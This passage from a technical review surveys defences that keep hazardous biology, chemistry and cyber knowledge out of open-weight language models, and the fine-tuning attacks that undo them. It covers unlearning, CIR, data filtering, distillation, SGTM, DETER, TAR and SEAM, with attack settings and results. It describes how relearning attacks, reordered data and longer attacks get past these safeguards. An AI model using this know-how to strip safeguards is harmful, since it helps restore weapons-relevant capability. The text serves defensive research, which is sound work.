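Some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be better guessing on guessable questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which its attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the remaining questions. Years avoids this problem because every option is a year, so length doesn't give away the answer.

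### Information that is present but hard to use

Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to use the information. If the weights held an encrypted list of combinations, along with clues that would reveal the key after a trillion years of computing, the mutual information would be as high as for a plain list. Zero mutual information is enough to make a model safe from unlimited training, but it isn't strictly necessary. Deeb and Roger accept this and defend the stricter goal of removing the information because it's hard to verify that information is inaccessible. Optimization obstruction depends entirely on attackers being unable to use information that is still in the weights.

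*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds for a model's outputs and its hidden states (internal activations). The last part of the model can make the outputs reveal almost nothing about an answer that the hidden states still encode.

In the held-out-fact test, well-hidden facts can look like missing ones. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They split the facts into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. They aimed to suppress the groups through separate mechanisms, so that an attacker who disabled one would leave another in place.

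One experiment applied the unlearning method RMU to Zephyr 7B, using three separate sets of facts, A, B and C, from the WMDP benchmark. After ordinary RMU, retraining on questions from C brought accuracy on A to 43%. After a layered version of RMU, the same retraining brought it to only 26%, about what guessing would give. But when the attacker retrained the layered model on plain text about the facts in B, accuracy on A rose to 44%. At least some of A was therefore probably still in the weights, even though retraining on C had not recovered it. A fair test would have to try several choices of facts to retrain on and several text formats.

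### Later tests that confirm or contradict the result

Other researchers have found the same kind of recovery. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU and another method by training them on unrelated data. Qian and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy classifier, where relearning one group of unlearned points restored 93% of the original performance on another group. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased concepts could re-emerge even after fine-tuning on unrelated logical clauses.

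Recovery isn't always specific to the unlearned facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. The retraining attack raised accuracy on the unlearned material by about 17 percentage points, but it also repaired the model as a whole, raising general accuracy to 55%. Some badly damaged Llama models barely recovered, but that shouldn't count as successful removal.

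Sondej and Yang present the main challenge to Deeb and Roger, attributing the earlier failures to collateral damage. They found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" by 84% as much. Most of what the model lost was therefore a general ability to recall capitals, which an attacker can restore by training on other capitals. In their experiments, any unlearning achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, while unlearning achieved after that point could usually be reversed. Sondej and Yang argue that Deeb and Roger saw almost no robustness because their experiments allowed 5% damage, though that limit applied to accuracy rather than loss.

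CIR finds the directions in which activations and gradients commonly vary across the training text and removes them before each weight update. What remains should be specific to the fact being unlearned. The researchers combine CIR with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain blocks within the layers away from their original values.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and added their own technique, minor component unlearning (MCU), which keeps the unlearning loss away from the directions in which activations vary most. The table shows percent accuracy on the held-out questions.

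| Unlearning method | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | not reported | 57.6 | not reported |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0 | 69.0 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
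| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The older methods mostly fail again. After gradient ascent, the attacked model beats the original on biology, which is why Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same extra training before comparing them. With CIR and MCU, accuracy stays near guessing, and general knowledge, measured by MMLU, drops from 65.1% to no lower than 64.5%. The combination also resisted an attack that trained the model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. The main weakness is the small sample, since a fifth of 144 biology questions is only about 29.

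*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also reports little recovery, using a method that trains the model to reply "No idea" to the questions it should forget. Fine-tuning on other topics brought back little of the forgotten material, and fine-tuning on part of that material brought back little or none of the rest.

It's tempting to read these results as the first real removal of hazardous facts, but the theory that Xiao and colleagues offer points partly the other way. In their simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k is

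recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, T is now the number of attack steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as many steps to restore, but it does get restored. They explain CIR in similar terms, as placing the changes where the attacker's loss has little curvature and training is slow. That would be optimization obstruction, with the same cause as the slow weight y in the toy loss described earlier. And if training on T really did lead back to the original model, the bound implies that the released weights and T must together have held the missing facts.

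Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument for the case where the attacker has unlimited training steps. They expect low-variance directions to hold details specific to each example, so the attacker's gradients there should cancel out instead of adding up to the missing facts. If so, the attacker is limited by the data, and more steps wouldn't help. But if the examples share even a weak pattern in those directions, a larger dataset could bring it out. Scores near guessing after 100 epochs are consistent with both possibilities. Some of the attacks peaked in accuracy before they ended, which is mild evidence that running them longer would not have recovered more.

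## Keeping the knowledge out of the weights: data filtering and distillation

Unlearning starts from a model that already holds the hazardous knowledge, so the developer has to show afterwards that none of it is left. Data filtering removes the relevant text from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists, and it requires someone to label a vast amount of text correctly. Distillation works on existing models, and knowledge localization tolerates more labelling mistakes.

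### How the filter works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict general text. The pretraining data for *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million web documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers built an automatic two-stage filter.

The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's collection on hazardous biology. They kept 6,178 terms that were typical of these papers and less common in general biology papers.

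The second stage is a classifier, a smaller model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads only the flagged documents and returns to the training data any that look harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents used in annealing, a short final phase of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

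The keyword list is deliberately crude. On one test set it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Much of what the strong filter deletes is therefore ordinary science.

Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. To reach the same total, the filtered models were trained on some of their remaining text more than once. The researchers stopped training there because the unfiltered model had scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of the same size.

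### Scores before and after the attack

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio by using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions, leaving 868. They also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model sees no answer options and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as most probable. Guessing scores about 25% on this version too. The table gives percent accuracy before any attack.

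| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

Filtering does little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and the general average by about half a point. The weak filter seems to have improved the average, but nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

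The filtered models score near chance on the cloze questions but about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain their gap to the unfiltered model, since extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about two points each. The ten points above chance could come from test-taking tricks, documents that the filter missed, or general biology that lets a model work out some of the answers. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so it would be wrong to assume that filtering removed all of the targeted knowledge.

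For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the WMDP team's hazardous papers for two epochs, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They ran it twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest attack in the earlier studies they compared it with had 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

O'Brien and colleagues report the outcome as curves rather than final scores. They found that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length and outperformed existing post-training defences by more than a factor of ten.

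This is a strong result, but it doesn't measure removal directly. The attack data includes papers that the WMDP team used to write the test questions, so the attacker was supplying many of the answers, and even a model that knew nothing could learn them. The test therefore measures how slowly a model learns new biology from two passes through about 24,000 papers, and a longer attack or a better dataset could teach it more.

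A second attack gives better evidence of what the weights contain. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches a model little or nothing about the answers. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training defence, quickly lost their protection. Training on unrelated text can restore knowledge that a defence has hidden, but not knowledge the model never learned. Filtering therefore passes a test similar to the held-out-fact test that Deeb and Roger used.

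How much protection the filter gives depends on whether the attacker is short of compute or data. The full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, while training the model took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker almost nothing. They expect the bottleneck to be data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they argue that a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to put together. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

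### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker can give a filtered model the missing knowledge without changing its weights, by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. The model can then answer questions about the text, because filtering doesn't remove its ability to use information in the prompt or search results.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered model.

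Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. It adds small sets of weights to several layers and trains them so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in a completely different direction than before, while activations on harmless text stay the same. This disrupts how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt.

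The combination also helped against two other attacks. One puts 16 solved example questions in the prompt, which filtering alone had resisted less well than circuit breaking. The other alters the model's activations while it runs. Against fine-tuning, the researchers say only that circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements", which fits how quickly it failed on its own. When they used fine-tuning and open-book questions together, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

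How much this matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is convincing for a fact the paper states plainly, but less so if the attacker needs help understanding the paper or combining it with others, which a capable model does well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available but recommends using it with other layers of protection, partly because of this weakness.

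The researchers also added false biology to the annealing data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an uninformed one, but this didn't work. The false documents slowed the attack a little on multiple-choice questions, but they often raised the model's scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that training on text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

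Filtering also works poorly against harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team argues that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text.

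### A model that never saw the data as the benchmark

A model trained on everything except the hazardous text is the natural benchmark for removal, because perfect removal would leave a model like it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this model the oracle and use it to ask whether a defended model that matches the oracle's outputs must also lack the hazardous knowledge.

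They first trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. For comparison, they trained a new network with random weights to copy the oracle in the same way.

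All three models now behaved as if they knew no Korean. The researchers then fine-tuned each on Korean text for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language far faster than the oracle, while the new network learned at about the oracle's speed. A second experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern. So a perfect match in outputs doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

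The oracle still learned some Korean during the attack because the attacker trained it on Korean data. The information bound doesn't stop a model from learning what the attack data contains, so this isn't a failure of removal.

An attacker who downloads a filtered model can add the missing knowledge, usually in much less time than it would take to train a new model, because the filtered model already has a grasp of language, general science and the ability to learn from text. Filtering cannot prevent this without also making the model useless for harmless fine-tuning on new subjects.

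The never-trained model's relearning time therefore serves as a benchmark for other defences. If a defended model relearns faster than the never-trained model, its weights probably still hold something useful. If it relearns more slowly, the defence must be doing more than removing knowledge, either by obstructing training or by having damaged the model's general ability to learn. The comparison depends on the filter, though, because a benchmark model that learned some of the knowledge from documents the filter missed will relearn too quickly and make other defences look better than they are.

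### Distilling an unlearned model

The success of the new network suggested a method. Developers who already have a model rarely have an oracle to copy, but they can make a rough substitute by unlearning. Lee and colleagues call the result Unlearn-and-Distill, and it has two steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model, so that it stops showing the unwanted knowledge.
2. Train a new network with random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on a large body of unlabelled text.

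In distillation, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. A teacher that has undergone unlearning may still hold the knowledge in its weights, but the student never receives those weights. It is trained only on the teacher's outputs, from which unlearning has removed most signs of the knowledge.

The researchers tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In both the Korean and the arithmetic experiments, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, because a student can only be as good as its teacher's outputs. The RMU teacher had kept 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a better method.

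The case for calling this removal is strong but not conclusive. The distillation text doesn't have to be labeled, so it can include Korean. The student is trained to match the teacher's uninformative predictions on that Korean text, so training does little to teach it the language, but the network still processes the unwanted information. The evidence that it doesn't retain this information comes from experiments.

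Training a new network from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers developed a second method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. For example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. With both at 1, nothing of the old model remains, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. The repair stops when the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

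More damage made the models harder to retrain but also made the repair longer. For Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in proportion to the length of the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to check every document. RepNoise, tested for comparison, lost much of its effect when the attack ran for 500 steps.

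The noise matters less than the method's name suggests. For most values of α, changing β made little difference, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, because scaling the weights back up reverses it. Anything this version erases must therefore disappear during the distillation that follows, as the student relearns the abilities it is trained on and overwrites some of the others.

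The length of the distillation therefore matters, and it was very short in the most realistic experiment. The researchers applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B to protect it against relearning the biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so they only shrank the weights, by a quarter, before distilling on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU scores dropped by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

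The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which is plausible given how well the longer runs worked. The strongest evidence for distillation therefore comes from models with about 100 million parameters and from skills such as Korean. It remains to be seen whether a full-length run would remove hazardous biology from a large model.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

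Filtering fails when the labels are wrong, because the model learns from every hazardous document that the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this by training the model on the hazardous text but steering what it learns into a small set of weights, which they delete before release. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), improves on an earlier technique called gradient routing.

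Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 units in the block that processes each word separately. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, and each group changes the weights differently:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. The method sets the gradient for all other weights to zero.
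- On text labelled as safe, the method switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as normal and any weight can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method could still fail if training on unlabelled hazardous text stored hazardous knowledge in the ordinary weights. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, they contribute most to predicting such text, so they also receive most of the updates from it. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights.

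To measure leakage, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled in one run. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was about 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

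The relearning test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers compared SGTM with RMU and two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

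| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original training text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models needed 60% to 70% of that amount to catch up, so the attacker was close to repeating the biology part of pretraining. The RMU model needed less than 10%, which suggests that most of its biology knowledge had stayed in the weights.

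SGTM does as well as the strict filter here while keeping more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. However, its loss on general text was slightly higher than a normally trained model's, which the researchers equate to losing 5% of the training computation in one part of the paper and 6% in another. A generally weaker model might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. When the researchers compared SGTM with filtered models that they had stopped early to match its general loss, SGTM's later progress in relearning matched the weak-filter model's. Its apparent edge over the weak filter may therefore be partly due to its higher general loss.

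Deleting the reserved weights makes a stronger case that the knowledge is gone than training a model to suppress it, because the attacker never receives the weights that held most of it. Only the knowledge that leaked into the rest of the network remains. The developer can also keep the complete version for trusted users, such as researchers working on defences against disease. But SGTM has to be part of pretraining, so it can't be applied to an existing model, and like filtering, it is unlikely to stop someone from supplying the knowledge in a prompt.

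### Filtering studies from 2026

Two 2026 studies examine how filtering changes with scale, though both used models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Both filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models learn too little about weapons for the usual tests to be informative.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their filter removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, so it can delete one sentence about a disease from an article on farming. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

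Filtering also didn't stop these models from learning to refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The researchers think this is because a model can easily distinguish a subject it was trained on from one it wasn't.

The results on fine-tuning are more modest. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore a model with medical tokens removed as to restore one treated with RMU. A model trained on filtered documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens to restore as the RMU model, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over post-training defences.

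Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a result even less favorable to filtering in *DETER*. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on documents filtered to remove medical content, then fine-tuned it on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. After only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the model predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

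This result seems to conflict with a filtered model's resistance to 305 million tokens because the two attacks had different goals. Predicting PubMed text depends partly on the vocabulary and layout of medical papers, which a model can probably learn from a few dozen examples, whereas answering questions about specific findings requires knowing those findings. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models had already learned the format of encyclopedia articles, so they couldn't improve by learning it and needed far more text. Relearning times from different studies are therefore comparable only if the attackers had to recover the same thing.

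It is also uncertain whether the results carry over to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this an open question for models trained on biological sequences, where developers already rely on filtering. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

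Glarou and Jaggi's main contribution is DETER, a method that makes it harder to teach a filtered model the removed knowledge. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, DETER takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. At a billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed for the PubMed attack from 100,000 to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 150,000. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at a billion.

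The filtered model is the benchmark for removal, so if a model takes 20 times as long to relearn, some of its resistance must come from something else. The repeated gradient ascent steps probably left the weights in a state from which medical text is harder to learn, which is optimization obstruction added to removal. They may also have removed a little medical knowledge that had slipped past the filter, but the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up, and removing the last traces seems unlikely to multiply that by 20. The obstacle is still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

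## Training against simulated attackers: TAR and SEAM

DETER made a filtered model harder to teach by repeatedly pushing it away from the deleted text. A more direct way to obstruct an attack is to simulate it while building the defence. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Real attackers can train for longer or with other settings, so the protection must also work against attacks that the developer never simulated.

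### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed releasing weights that are as hard to adapt to a harmful task as random weights. An attacker would then gain nothing by downloading them. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will respond to later training.

Each round of MLAC has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains the current model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then changes the starting weights, θ, to lower

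ℓ_desired(θ) − (1/K) × Σ ℓ_harmful(θₖ)

where θₖ stands for the weights after k steps of the simulated attack. The first term keeps the model good at its intended task. The second favours starting points from which the attack goes badly.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted the model to predict people's professions from short biographies, but not their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because an untrained network could otherwise learn to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attackers tried 50 combinations of settings and did about as well with the MLAC model as with an untrained network. A version with no simulated attack gave no visible protection. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to protect the model, even though the attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps.

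That last result raised the hope that simulating a short attack during training could protect a model against a much longer one. But the experiment measured how accurate an attacker could get with little data, and Henderson and colleagues left the question of computing time to later work. They also warned that an attacker could get around the defense by resetting part of the network, although this would discard some of the pretraining that made the model worth downloading.

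### How TAR simulates an attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), first adds an ordinary safeguard, then trains the model to retain that safeguard when attacked.

For hazardous knowledge, the ordinary safeguard is Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on other text. If this training fully succeeded, the activations would still identify the current token, because each token has its own vector, but they would contain no information about the text before it. Random Mapping is easy to undo. With this safeguard alone, the model's score on WMDP-Bio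 rose from 27.3% before any attack to an average of 61.6% afterwards.

TAR then runs 750 rounds of training, each with four steps:

1. Fine-tune the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, measure a "tamper-resistance loss" on a separate batch of hazardous text. This loss is high if the attack is working.
3. Average the gradients of those losses.
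4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and update them with the averaged gradient, together with the gradient of a loss that protects general ability.

Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how a small change to the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model this large. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights, so it can apply a gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original ones.

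The full objective is to minimize

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss and the two λ values set the balance. For biology, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. The retain loss is

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

Here L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text x, h denotes the model's activations, and θ₀ denotes the weights after Random Mapping. The squared term penalizes any change in how the model processes harmless text.

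### Losses for knowledge and for refusal

MLAC trains the model to raise the attacker's own loss. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted that loss to stay high as the simulated attack continued. When they tried this approach, the model learned to make the loss very high at the start of the attack, but it soon fell and stayed low.

For hazardous knowledge, TAR therefore maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy is highest when a model gives every possible next token the same probability. A model close to that point can't predict hazardous text well, because a low loss requires putting most of the probability on the right token. Under this entropy objective, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

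Uniform predictions don't produce a polite refusal, so for refusal training TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one answer over another. Each training example pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request. The simulated attacker trains on the harmful answers, and the outer loss is low if the attacked model still prefers the refusals.

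This version was much less effective. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, prompts designed to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The score on a test of conversational ability dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large loss for a small reduction in harmful answers.

### TAR's results on hazardous knowledge

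The knowledge version was far more successful in the researchers' own tests. The table gives percent accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP and on general questions from the parts of MMLU unrelated to the hazardous subject. The last column is the average over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks were 500 steps long.

| Subject | Defence | General, before attack | Hazardous, before attack | Hazardous, after attack |
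|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

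No earlier method had come close to this, but TAR lowered the model's general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Data filtering, by comparison, lowered MMLU scores by less than two points.

The averages also make TAR look more dependable than it was. On biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. An attacker can try many settings and keep the best result, so the best attack is a better measure of security than the average. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against methods that train only a few parameters and against some learning rates that it hadn't simulated.

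A developer can fix a known weakness by simulating the attack that exploits it. One type of attack, which trained on harmless text before the hazardous text, had restored biology accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of it to the simulations lowered this to 29.7%. This helps a developer who can guess what attackers will do, but it also suggests that the protection is partly specific to the simulated attacks.

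TAR seems to work partly by letting the attack damage the model. Without Random Mapping, attacks that trained the model on biology lowered its biology accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. The researchers also report that attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge left general accuracy low. They accept this because they consider the attacker responsible for keeping the model useful. But the same damage could also affect an innocent user whose data happens to contain some hazardous text. Clean data did not cause this damage. Fine-tuning the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

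### Attacks longer than the simulation

The 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the 2025 version claims only hundreds. Between the two versions, another team found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that overrode their random seeds, so their test attacks had used only orderings already used in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orderings. The attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps in every run, but the results varied after that.

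A plateau of 500 steps is still about eight times as long as the simulated attack, so some of the protection extends to longer attacks. The researchers also found that lengthening the simulation from 8 to 64 steps made the plateaus higher and longer. A developer can therefore increase resistance by using more computing time.

However, TAR requires many more training steps from the developer than from the attacker. It used 48,000 simulated attack steps (750 rounds of 64) to produce a plateau of about 500 steps. If the plateau always lasted eight times as long as each simulated attack, the developer would need simulations of 1,250 steps to withstand 10,000, the length of the main attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. That would total about 940,000 steps over 750 rounds, and an attacker could respond by training for 20,000.

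The training objective measures harmfulness only at points up to the last simulated step, so it can establish at most weak resistance, and only against attacks like the simulated ones.

Zloczower and colleagues find the same limitation in every defence they survey. Each depends on a finite model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a limited change to the weights. They suggest that a defended model may start on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, which continued training crosses until it reaches a slope. Following research on fooling image classifiers, they also say testers should check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't help it, since most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. TAR wasn't among the six defences they tested, so their results don't measure how long it would last.

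### Opposing gradients in SEAM

If a long enough attack will eventually succeed, a developer could try to leave the attacker with a useless model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM for this purpose. SEAM looks for weights where the harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions, so that a training step that makes the model more harmful also reduces its general ability. It does this without simulating a sequence of attack steps.

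SEAM's distinctive loss is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

Here g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful question-and-answer pairs, and g_b is the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

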